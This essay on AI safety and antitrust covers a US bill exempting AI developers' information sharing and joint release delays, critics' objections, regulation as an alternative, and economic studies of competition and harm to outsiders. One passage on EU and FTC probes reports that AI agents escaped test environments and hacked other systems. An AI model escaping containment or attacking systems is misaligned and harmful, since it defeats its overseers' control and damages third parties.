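Most of these are harms to outsiders, which the consumer welfare standard tends to leave out. The attack on the hospital would probably fall under the items on cyber weapons or infrastructure, and a group that shares security information among hospitals and other health organisations has endorsed the bill. Smaller harms would not qualify, so developers could not rely on the bill to share information about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to individual users.

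*Sharing information.* Companies could share information or help each other with a covered risk if they do so in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with that risk. If Alder tells Birch how attackers got around its safeguards, Birch would have to use the information for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses, so its sales staff could not take the information to Alder's customers. This part of the bill does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information.

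The ban on boycotts could cause trouble in the case the sponsors emphasise. Alder and Birch could share a list of accounts they suspect of distillation, and each could decide for itself whether to block them. But if they agreed to block every account on the list, an account holder might call that a boycott. The companies would then probably have to rely on the bill's other provision, which covers joint limits on the use of AI.

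The bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI if their only purpose is to reduce a risk the bill covers. Just Security gives the example of an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time but fear losing ground to the others. Under the bill, they could all agree to a longer period.

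Before they start, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they do not need the department's approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for the delay. The notice stays secret, because the bill exempts it from freedom of information requests and lets the government use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. A customer waiting for a better model might never learn that an agreement delayed it.

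Schiff's office says price fixing, market division, boycotts and monopolization would stay illegal, but the bill's text applies that list only to the provision on sharing information. An agreement on prices would almost certainly fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway, but a joint delay that forced out a smaller competitor would be a harder case. The drafters could remove the doubt by extending the list to both provisions.

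*Burden of proof.* The exemption is an affirmative defence, so companies taken to court must prove that it applies. They must show it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. The purpose counts as exclusive only if any other motives account for an insubstantial part of the conduct.

This could be difficult even for an honest company. Suppose Alder and Birch delay their models because tests reveal a real danger, but Birch's model was already running late and its managers are relieved. A plaintiff who found the managers' emails would argue that Birch had joined the agreement to catch up. If the defence failed, the plaintiff could still recover three times its loss. The strict test makes abuse harder, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep advising against cooperation, which is the problem the bill is meant to solve.

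*Injunctions.* Under the bill, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the conduct if the companies fail to prove their defence. Even if they prove it, the Attorney General could stop the conduct by showing that it is likely to increase the covered risks overall. A pause that let a Chinese developer take the lead might be stopped on this ground. But the government could not stop an otherwise protected delay merely because it raised prices or deprived customers of better models.

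The 2015 act is a good precedent for sharing information but not for agreeing to delay, because a joint delay necessarily leaves customers with fewer or worse products and a warning about malware normally does not. The supporters' proposals gradually expanded from sharing information to agreeing on delays. The Law Reform Institute's draft of May 2025 covered only information and assistance. A version that Latta offered in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* protected exchanges of information to coordinate strategies on delay. The July bill protects the agreements themselves, but it sets stricter conditions for companies than the 2015 act, which requires only that they act for cybersecurity purposes.

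The bill had made no visible progress by August. At that point, FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) listed the last action as the House version's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Supporters had also tried a faster route through the defense bill that Congress passes every year. In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December.

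### Objections to an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave the first public sign of the Trump administration's attitude on 15 September. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time, as Godoy reported. Ferguson was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic, but his reasoning fits its proposal well. A company with $10 billion in revenue can easily afford a safety test that costs $20 million, but the same test could put a start-up out of business. If regulation keeps new companies out, an exemption then lets the established ones agree to compete less.

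Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar complaint to the administration. A moat is whatever protects a business from new rivals. The article describes the exemption that companies have sought from Congress and regulators as broad, while Gold calls the one in the defense bill narrow, so some of the disagreement may arise because the two sides are discussing different proposals.

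Ferguson's position disappointed some people. He had dissented in 2024 when the FTC voted to withdraw the old guidelines, and in March 2026 Felstead saw this as a sign that the agency might be willing to write new ones. It still might be, because guidelines would only explain what companies may already do, while an exemption would let them do more.

Two Republican senators were blunter on the same day. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*, relays a Politico report in which Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that companies about to destroy the world should simply stop. Josh Hawley refused to let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". Critics of corporate power also objected. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but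 proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

The critics are right that a joint delay can be profitable. The agreement between Alder and Birch raised each company's profit by $150 million. If each had been about to spend $1 billion training its next model, a year's delay would also have let it postpone that expense while still selling its current one. Amodei himself wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A profitable agreement can still protect the public, but the profit gives companies a reason to exaggerate a danger or prolong a delay after the danger has passed.

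Supporters have a good answer to Cruz, which is that if one developer stops and the others continue, the world is hardly safer and the careful company loses its influence. This argument applies to slowing down, but not to every precaution. Anthropic, for example, did not need an antitrust exemption to promise access for outside evaluators.

Their answer to Ferguson is weaker. S. 5105 imposes no new duties, so it would not by itself make starting an AI company harder. Just Security adds that the bill would help small developers, which do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum and are less able to afford long legal reviews. But the bill does not require large companies to include them. Amodei also wants governments to require other frontier developers to accept outside evaluators, so he is asking for both regulation and an exemption, as Ferguson said.

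Supporters answer Hawley's charge of collusion by saying that the companies would have to warn the Justice Department and prove their good faith in court. Just Security considers abuse "highly unlikely" under these conditions. That seems too confident for joint delays. The companies would hold the test results that show whether a danger is real, and the bill requires them only to describe the danger, not to hand over the evidence. Officials could easily be unable to tell whether a delay is necessary or just suits the companies. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could help, but the bill does not require companies to use them.

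The case for letting developers share information is much better. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". Even someone who thinks the developers are insincere could accept that argument, because an exemption for information alone would do customers little harm and would show whether the companies use it. Congress could pass that half of the bill first, then add the safeguards that Felstead wanted for pauses before it allowed joint delays. S. 5105 lets the government review a delay, but it also lets the companies keep the agreement secret and sets no end date.

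## View four: leave safety to regulation and keep it out of antitrust

People who hold the fourth view accept that AI developers can hurt outsiders, but they want a law other than antitrust to deal with it. They think antitrust officials should keep judging whether conduct harms competition, while legislators decide how safe a model has to be. They therefore oppose both using antitrust to punish unsafe developers and exempting developers from antitrust in the name of safety.

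### What competition officials can measure

Suppose Alder and Birch want to delay their next models, and the government's economists calculate that the delay would cost customers $500 million. The developers reply that the delay would lower the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Lowering it by one in a thousand would be worth $1 billion, more than the $500 million cost, but lowering it by one in five thousand would be worth only $200 million, which is less. Economists can learn a lot about prices from sales records, but nothing that would help them choose between those two probabilities.

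Antitrust cases are also slow compared with AI development. The German Facebook case lasted more than eight years, and a developer may replace a model within months.

Supporters of this view also fear that allowing safety as a goal of antitrust would lead to demands to include other goals. If judges let developers restrict competition to prevent accidents, steelmakers could ask for the same treatment to save jobs, and newspapers to protect democracy. Someone would then have to rank these goals, which elected legislators normally do. Even if judges made an exception only for safety, because it concerns people's lives, makers of drugs, cars and aircraft could ask for it too.

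### The engineers who refused to bid

The leading American case on safety as a defence is the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who helped design things like bridges, airports and factories. Its code of ethics forbade them to give a client any price information that would allow a comparison with other engineers. The client had to choose an engineer by reputation and then negotiate a fee. If they could not agree, the client could drop that engineer and try another. An engineer whose client insisted on competing bids had to withdraw.

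A town that needs a bridge might have three good engineers to choose from, who would charge $80,000, $100,000 and $130,000. Under the code, the town might approach the most expensive one first and never learn what the others would have charged.

The government sued in 1972. The society admitted the ban but argued that it protected the public. It said that designing a sound and economical structure takes a lot of testing and calculation, and that an engineer who won the job with a very low bid would be tempted to skimp on them. AI developers who say that rivalry forces them to cut safety work make much the same argument.

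The trial court struck down the ban without deciding whether competitive bidding had ever led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court held that the question did not matter. The rule of reason considers only effects on competition, so the ban would have been unlawful even if the society had proved that low bids had led to dangerous work. The society's defence also relied on the harm that the law prohibits, because the ban could remove the temptation to skimp only if it kept fees up.

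The Court called the safety defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, and judges could not reconsider that choice industry by industry. So many products can injure people that an exception for dangerous ones would practically repeal the act. An industry that believed competition did not suit it could ask Congress for an exemption like those granted to farm cooperatives and insurers.

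The society's best counterargument was that a federal law, the Brooks Act, required the government to choose its own engineers in much the same way. The Court answered that although a buyer may choose not to compare prices, sellers may not conspire to make that choice for every buyer.

All eight justices who took part agreed that the ban was illegal. Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, doubted that the Court should go so far, because a medical association's standards of competence may reduce the number of doctors and still be worth having. He would have rejected the engineers' ban simply for being too broad, since it applied even when a client had given several engineers complete information about the project.

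The Court said that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety. That is plausible for the town that buys the bridge, but much less so for someone who drives under it and has no part in the bargain. This gap matters for AI, which can also harm people who did not buy it. However, the Court's ruling did not depend on competition being safe in every case. The Court accepted that there might be exceptions and left them to Congress. Someone can therefore believe that the AI race is dangerous and still agree with the Court that Congress should be the one to stop it.

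### Which quality arguments still work

Competitors can defend a restriction that helps buyers choose. The Court accepted that ethical rules may promote competition between professionals, and the engineers could still ask permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), it accepted that limits on dentists' advertising might help competition if they kept patients from being misled. AI developers could similarly argue that a common way of reporting security tests lets customers compare models.

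For safety reasons, a company can also restrict how others sell its product. The engineers' ruling cites a case in which a maker of hair products stopped a wholesaler from selling professional treatments to the general public. Such limits are lawful if they do not harm competition and genuinely protect the public or protect the seller from liability. A developer could rely on this reasoning to justify requiring cloud companies to check the identity of its model's users.

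Industries can write safety standards too, but the process has to be fair. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned a private association's electrical code, which many state and local governments routinely adopted into law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting with people who would vote to keep a competitor's plastic conduit out of the code. The Court upheld damages against them. It did not object to standards based on expert judgment, as long as the procedures prevent members with a financial interest from biasing the result. A safety standard written only by the largest AI developers would be open to legal challenge on that ground.

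In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered limits on what colleges could offer student athletes. The colleges' association argued partly that it served an important noncommercial purpose, and the Court replied, quoting the engineers' case, that such arguments are "properly addressed to Congress". Even a good justification fails if a less restrictive rule would achieve the same benefit. *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, says the Court agreed with the lower courts that the association could achieve any benefits to competition with much less restrictive rules. European law leaves somewhat more room for wider benefits.

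### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

Most antitrust specialists who answered a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed a special exemption for AI safety. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked what the law should do if competing developers agreed that safety required them to slow down or coordinate new releases. The most common answer was that Congress should not pass an exemption but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several respondents suggested business review letters or advisory opinions, and one wanted the agencies to answer requests for them promptly.

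One respondent noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors. Another wanted regulation in advance because, in this person's view, the major developers had already shown that they were not motivated by avoiding risks to society. A third argued that weighing safety against competition is beyond the agencies' expertise, may conflict with the engineers' case and would open antitrust to many other goals. This respondent still wanted guidance, partly because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

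The respondents are well qualified on antitrust. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2025) listed 25 panel members, including former heads of the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. But the canvass is not a representative survey. The Chamber chose the panel, published the answers anonymously and let members skip a question, for instance because of a conflict of interest. It quoted seven answers without saying how many members replied, although an earlier canvass (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025) had given a count. One of the two suggested answers grouped together "an exemption or guidance", which most respondents wanted to treat separately. The results are decent evidence that an exemption is unpopular among experienced antitrust lawyers, but those lawyers have no special knowledge of how dangerous the AI race is.

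### Two jobs for two authorities

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) proposed dividing the work. Antitrust authorities would keep the market contestable, meaning that a newcomer with a better model could realistically challenge the leaders. A regulator would set safety standards for the most capable models, whoever made them.

Antitrust officials would watch for prices set below cost to drive out competitors, exclusive deals for computing power, and purchases of promising start-ups. Vipra and Korinek want officials to be able to block harmful acquisitions in advance, because a buyer can absorb a start-up's technology before a court undoes the deal. Break-ups would be a last resort.

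The regulator could require companies to publish information about their models' performance and safety, meet minimum standards and accept audits. It might even license developers and withdraw the licence of any that caused serious harm. Vipra and Korinek also borrow an idea from banking. Large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks, and the regulator could similarly require frontier developers to spend a proportionate amount on safety research.

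They justify this regulation partly by arguing that the market for the best models tends towards monopoly, so customers can't discipline a careless developer by switching to a competitor. That premise looks weaker now that several developers compete closely. But the proposal doesn't depend on that premise, because the externality justifies a safety regulator even in a competitive market.

Safety regulation and antitrust can interfere with each other. Vipra and Korinek acknowledge that safety rules often impose fixed costs, which large companies bear more easily, and they expect antitrust authorities to offset this advantage. A cheaper solution would be to apply the strictest rules only to the most capable models, so that a start-up with a modest model would not have to pay for tests designed for much larger competitors.

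### Obeying the law is not a conspiracy

Regulation has a legal advantage over a voluntary agreement. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court considered rent limits on about 23,000 homes in Berkeley, California. Landlords argued that the limits were price fixing. The Court accepted that antitrust law would have applied if the landlords had voluntarily agreed to hold rents down, even out of concern for their tenants. But the city had imposed the limits, and people who obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

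The same reasoning would apply to AI. If Alder and Birch agree to test their models for 90 days before release, they risk an antitrust case. If a law requires every developer to do so, they can comply without an antitrust exemption, even though the effect on customers may be the same. Competitors are also generally allowed to lobby together for such a law.

The protection weakens if the government lets companies make the important decisions. The Court had earlier struck down a California scheme in which wine producers set resale prices and the state enforced those prices without checking whether they were reasonable. A state law that made developers wait "as long as the industry considers necessary" could fail for a similar reason. Congress has more freedom than a state because it can change the Sherman Act.

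### The regulatory tools in late 2026

Europe has the most direct powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their developers under the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The power to restrict access matters most for a dangerous model, because a fine comes after the damage.

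The first test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption exempts such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the act has a serious gap, because a model can cause harm, such as by attacking a hospital, before it is sold.

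In the United States, the FTC is investigating AI safety under its consumer protection power over unfair or deceptive practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

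The FTC has a fairly simple deception case against a developer that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have. To prove that a practice is unfair, the agency must show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs. It has counted injuries to people who never bought the product, such as victims of spyware that someone else installed on their phones, so patients whose records a hacker stole might count too. But the agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation, and it usually acts after something has gone wrong.

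Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would act earlier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises what it would require:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block its release, internal use or training.
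- The outside evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit in September become compulsory for every frontier developer.
- Developers wait before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- The government moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei suggests that the waiting period last perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. The difference helps explain why he wants a law, since a company that was the only one to wait three months could fall far behind.

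Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power as a way to control the overall pace. An agency would stop a developer from going past a threshold until its safety and security had caught up. Parekh compares the combination of thresholds and blocking powers to a licence to train. He contrasts it with an essay that OpenAI's leaders published the same day, which called for shared limits on capabilities but gave the government no role in enforcing them.

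The November plan needs much less help from antitrust law than Amodei's September proposal for coordination between companies. If an agency sets the thresholds, each developer only has to obey them, and the reasoning in the Berkeley case applies.

### Is regulation missing, slow or captured?

The most obvious objection is that the United States has no such law. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

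Supporters of regulation can reply that an antitrust exemption such as S. 5105 would also need approval from the same Congress and president. States can act without either, and Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed. These replies don't fully answer the objection, because until Congress acts, no federal agency has a general power to stop a dangerous training run, and a state may find it hard to regulate developers based elsewhere.

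Regulation is also slow, a criticism Amodei makes of political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. But an abuse-of-dominance case can take even longer, and the authority has to start a new one for the next company. Officials can apply a safety law to every developer at once, though the law will go out of date unless the legislature lets an agency revise the technical standards.

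Critics also worry that the companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but he is suspicious of Amodei for a different reason, which is that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that bank supervisors influence banks only because they are backed by serious government penalties, while the independent monitor that Amodei proposed in September would not be.

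Karpf's criticism is an argument for stronger regulation, and Amodei's later plan partly answers it by giving the government power to block models. Amodei now writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Sacks's charge, like Ferguson's in September, is harder to dismiss, because expensive rules could keep out new competitors whatever Amodei intends. But moving safety into antitrust would not avoid political influence. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) returned to its panel that November, it noted that many members had already complained that antitrust had become too political. An exemption for joint delays would give the companies more control than a captured regulator might, because they would decide when to slow down. A regulator can at least publish its standards and reasons, which smaller developers and the public can then challenge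 in court.

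## Does competition reduce harms that fall on outsiders?

The four views disagree first about the effects of competition. People who want to break up concentrated markets expect rivalry to make AI companies easier to discipline, while those who want developers to cooperate blame rivalry for careless work. Economists have had the same argument about oil, banking and health care for decades, and their answers depend mostly on whether customers notice the harm and suffer from it.

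### Buchanan's case for the monopolist

In 1969 the economist James Buchanan pointed out that a monopoly can partly correct for pollution. A monopolist raises its price by producing less, which also reduces pollution if every unit pollutes. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) opens with the line that the monopolist is "the environmentalist's best friend", which people often attribute to Milton Friedman.

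Suppose buyers will take Q units of a chemical at a price of P = 100 − Q dollars. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $h of harm to people downstream, who neither make nor buy it. Competing firms push the price down to $20 and sell 80 units. A monopolist has to lower its price on every unit to sell one more, so an extra unit brings in only 100 − 2Q dollars. It stops expanding when that revenue falls to the $20 cost of production, at 40 units and a price of $60. Output is best for society when the last buyer values a unit at its full cost of 20 + h dollars, which gives Q = 80 − h.

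Total welfare is what the chemical is worth to buyers, minus the cost of making it and the harm it does:

$$W = (80-h)Q - \frac{Q^2}{2}$$

Competition therefore yields 3,200 − 80h, and monopoly yields 2,400 − 40h, so monopoly is better when h is more than 20. If each unit does $10 of harm, competition yields $2,400 and monopoly $2,000. At $30 of harm, competition yields $800 and monopoly $1,200. At $40 the monopolist happens to produce exactly the right amount. Above $40 even the monopolist produces too much, and above $60 society would be better off without the chemical than with the monopoly. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Market Structure and Externalities* states the general result that a competitive market always produces too much of such a harm, while other markets may produce too much or too little.

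Buyers still lose $2,400 under the monopoly, and $1,600 of that goes to the monopolist as profit. At $30 of harm a unit, the people downstream gain $1,200. A court applying the consumer welfare standard to a merger that created this monopoly would count the buyers' loss but not the downstream gain, so it would block the merger even though total welfare would rise.

Buchanan used the argument to criticise pollution taxes. If each unit causes $30 of harm, a tax of $30 per unit makes competing firms cut output to 50 units, the best amount, and welfare rises to $1,250. The same tax makes the monopolist cut output from 40 units to 25, and welfare falls from $1,200 to about $940. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2012) found something similar in the American cement industry. Policies that charged cement makers the full cost of their carbon emissions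 lowered total welfare, partly because market power was already limiting output and partly because unregulated foreign producers replaced domestic output.

But competition with the tax gives the highest welfare. So Buchanan's argument is a reason to tolerate a monopoly only when nobody can tax or regulate the harm directly.

### Oil and electricity

Asker and colleagues tested the argument on oil, where the OPEC cartel has long held back production. They used data on the costs and capacity of nearly every oil field since 1970 to work out which fields would have pumped oil under perfect competition. They estimate that market power kept about 67.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere between 1970 and 2021. At $250 of damage per tonne, they value the avoided emissions at about $4.1 trillion in present-day terms, more than the economic loss that market power caused.

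OPEC also increased emissions in one way. Its members own much of the world's cheapest oil, and when they held it back, other producers opened costlier fields whose oil takes more energy to extract and refine. Asker and colleagues found that the fall in total production lowered emissions far more than this shift to dirtier fields raised them.

The estimate probably overstates OPEC's climate benefit. The comparison with perfect competition also includes the effects of taxes, subsidies and politics. Oil that stays in the ground in one decade can be burned in the next, so much of the benefit comes from delay. The dollar figure also depends on the value assigned to a tonne of carbon, and at $125 a tonne it would be half as large.

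The evidence from electricity is weaker. *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?* examines the market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland in 1999, when both deregulation and new environmental rules took effect. Companies with market power cut their emissions by about 20% compared with other companies and with their own past. Changing costs explain about two-thirds of the fall in pollution, so market power explains at most a third.

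### When firms also choose how careful to be

In Buchanan's example each unit does a fixed amount of harm, but most companies can make their products safer. Suppose a filter costs $5 a unit and cuts the harm from $30 to $5. Buyers live upstream, so they don't care about the filter. A competing firm that installed it would have to charge $25 while its rivals charged $20, so it would lose all its customers. The monopolist has no rivals, but the filter would cut its profit from $1,600 to about $1,400, so it would not install one either.

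If the law required the filter, welfare would be about $2,440 under competition and $1,920 under monopoly. Without the filter, welfare is $800 under competition and $1,200 under monopoly. So the filter affects welfare much more than the number of firms does, and once every firm has to use it, competition is better again.

A monopolist might install the filter voluntarily if an accident could put it out of business. If there is a 5% chance each year of a spill so bad that the government closes the company, and the company's future profits are worth $14,000, the filter saves it an expected $700 a year and costs about $200. A competing firm that only breaks even has no future profits to protect, so the threat of closure gives it much less reason to be careful.

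Competition reduces harms that customers themselves suffer and can see coming, because they can leave a careless firm only if there is another one to go to. If customers instead prefer the careless firm, competition rewards carelessness.

### When one person's data reveals another's

Privacy is a harder case because people can harm each other just by using a service, which economists call a data externality. *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) cites research which found that DNA tests from 2% of a population are enough to identify nearly everyone else.

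Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist can collect too much data even if people understand exactly what they are agreeing to. Suppose a website is worth $10 to Ana. If she joins, she loses $8 worth of privacy. If she stays away, she still loses $6 worth, because the website can infer a lot about her from her friends. Joining therefore loses her only $2 more of privacy, and she would pay up to $8 for the service. If the website could infer nothing, she would pay only $2. Each new user makes staying away worse for others, so the monopolist may end up with too many users, whereas Buchanan's monopolist has too few.

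More websites might not solve this. Choi and colleagues also model a market with many small sites, none of which has enough data to profit from it alone. If data brokers buy and pool this data, too many sites can enter the market and together collect too much.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains why people sell their data so cheaply. Suppose two users have almost identical characteristics, and a platform would pay up to $1 for information about each. The first user values her privacy at 50 cents, so she sells. The platform now knows almost everything about the second user too, so he has little privacy left to protect and sells for almost nothing. His data also reveals hers, so her price falls to almost nothing as well. If he valued his privacy at $3, the two users would lose $3.50 of privacy in total, while the platform would gain about $2.

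They then let two platforms compete, and the results are mixed:

- *Competition can make things worse.* A rival can attract some users by offering them a place where fewer similar people reveal facts about them. Those users may get a better price for their data, but splitting the network cuts people off from friends and loses some of the benefits of sharing data. Total welfare can end up lower than under monopoly.
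- *Competition can also help.* If everyone benefits enough from being on the same platform, the threat that they will all move to the rival together can discipline the one they use. Total welfare can then be higher than under monopoly, although bad outcomes remain possible.

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) studies one company that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices, so it doesn't test whether rival data companies would help. But it finds that with many similar consumers, each person's data adds so little that the company can get it for almost nothing. This makes a break-up look unpromising, because even if Facebook's 32 million German users had been divided equally among four networks, each user's data would still have added very little.

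In this model, if people are unsure what they want, other people's data can help them choose, and a market may then produce too little data sharing. Sharing hurts people when they already know their own tastes and the producer uses the data mainly to charge them more.

These models show a limit of the German order against Facebook. Users can refuse to let Meta add their browsing history to their accounts, but Meta can still draw conclusions about them from the data of users who agree. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that giving people control over their own data is not enough, and they suggest that consumers could bargain as a group or that governments could tax targeted advertising. Acemoglu and colleagues propose an intermediary that would remove from each person's data whatever it reveals about people who refuse to share.

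The models also help explain why the form of the choice matters. In Choi and colleagues' model, a consent rule can be useless if the company is allowed to offer a discount to people who agree, because it can make the discount large enough to get their consent. Meta's fee for people who refuse tracking works much like such a discount. A rule that gives everyone the same service at the same price, which is closer to the 2019 order, works better. It can still fail if the company can infer most of the information anyway, and Choi and colleagues think governments may have to ban the collection of some kinds of data.

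None of the three papers measures the size of the externality on a real social network, but they weaken the assumption the Federal Court of Justice relied on, that competition would have produced a network that collected less data.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test cars for pollution at a fee set by the state. Drivers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe most of the fumes. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood.

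Each additional rival raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each rival turned slightly more than one in every hundred failures into a pass. The first rival had about three times the effect of an average one.

Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not pass more cars when there were more garages nearby, which is evidence against innocent explanations for the link between rivals and passes, such as better mechanics in busy areas. An extra rival also raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for cars from 2000 or earlier but by almost nothing for newer cars, for which the rules made it harder to cheat by erasing fault codes. Garages in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

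Garages had reason to be lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer can be worth far more in repairs than the test fee of $11 or $27. The state fixed the fee, so garages could not compete on price, which probably made leniency matter more than it would in an ordinary market.

Competition can encourage companies to cheat even when their customers don't know about it. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study in which carmakers that faced fiercer competition cheated more on emissions. Many Volkswagen owners didn't know that their cars broke the rules.

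Bond ratings are a similar case, because the company that issues a bond pays for the rating and investors rely on it. Bennett and colleagues cite Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings rose and became less accurate after a third agency entered the market.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hausman compared changes in several safety measures at reactors that were sold and reactors that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. She was a little more cautious in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), writing that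 safety had not worsened and may have improved.

Her explanation is that plant managers in a competitive market want to avoid safety incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut, while a regulated utility could often pass some of the cost of a shutdown on to its customers. So the new owners had a strong financial reason to prevent faults that stop a reactor.

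This is good news about minor incidents, but we can infer little from it about disasters. Meltdowns are too rare to compare their frequency in two groups of American reactors, and one could cause many times more damage than the reactor's owner could pay for. Federal inspectors also continued to supervise all the plants.

The sales don't isolate the effect of competition either. According to Bay Area Science's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, some supporters expected deregulation and consolidation to improve management. If they were right, part of the improvement may have come from companies that ran many reactors and learned from each. Hausman (2014) also noted that the country's reactors were aging and that some might struggle to stay profitable. The owners of those reactors would have less future profit to protect.

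### Hospitals and banks

Hospital patients bear the harm from bad care themselves, so competition ought to help them. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (2000) studied elderly American heart attack patients whose care the government's Medicare programme paid for at set prices. In 1991, patients in the most concentrated hospital markets were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the least concentrated ones.

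England has tried hospital competition twice, with opposite effects on heart attack deaths. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and could negotiate prices. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) found that competition shortened waiting lists but increased deaths from heart attacks. In 2006 the government fixed prices and let patients choose their hospital. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that heart attack deaths then fell more where hospitals faced more competition.

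One likely reason for the difference is that buyers in the 1990s could easily compare waiting times and prices but had very little information about death rates, so hospitals neglected what nobody was checking. After 2006, patients and their doctors had more information, and hospitals could no longer win business by charging less. Fixed prices seem to have made English hospitals safer and New York garages more lenient because both had to compete on whatever else their customers wanted.

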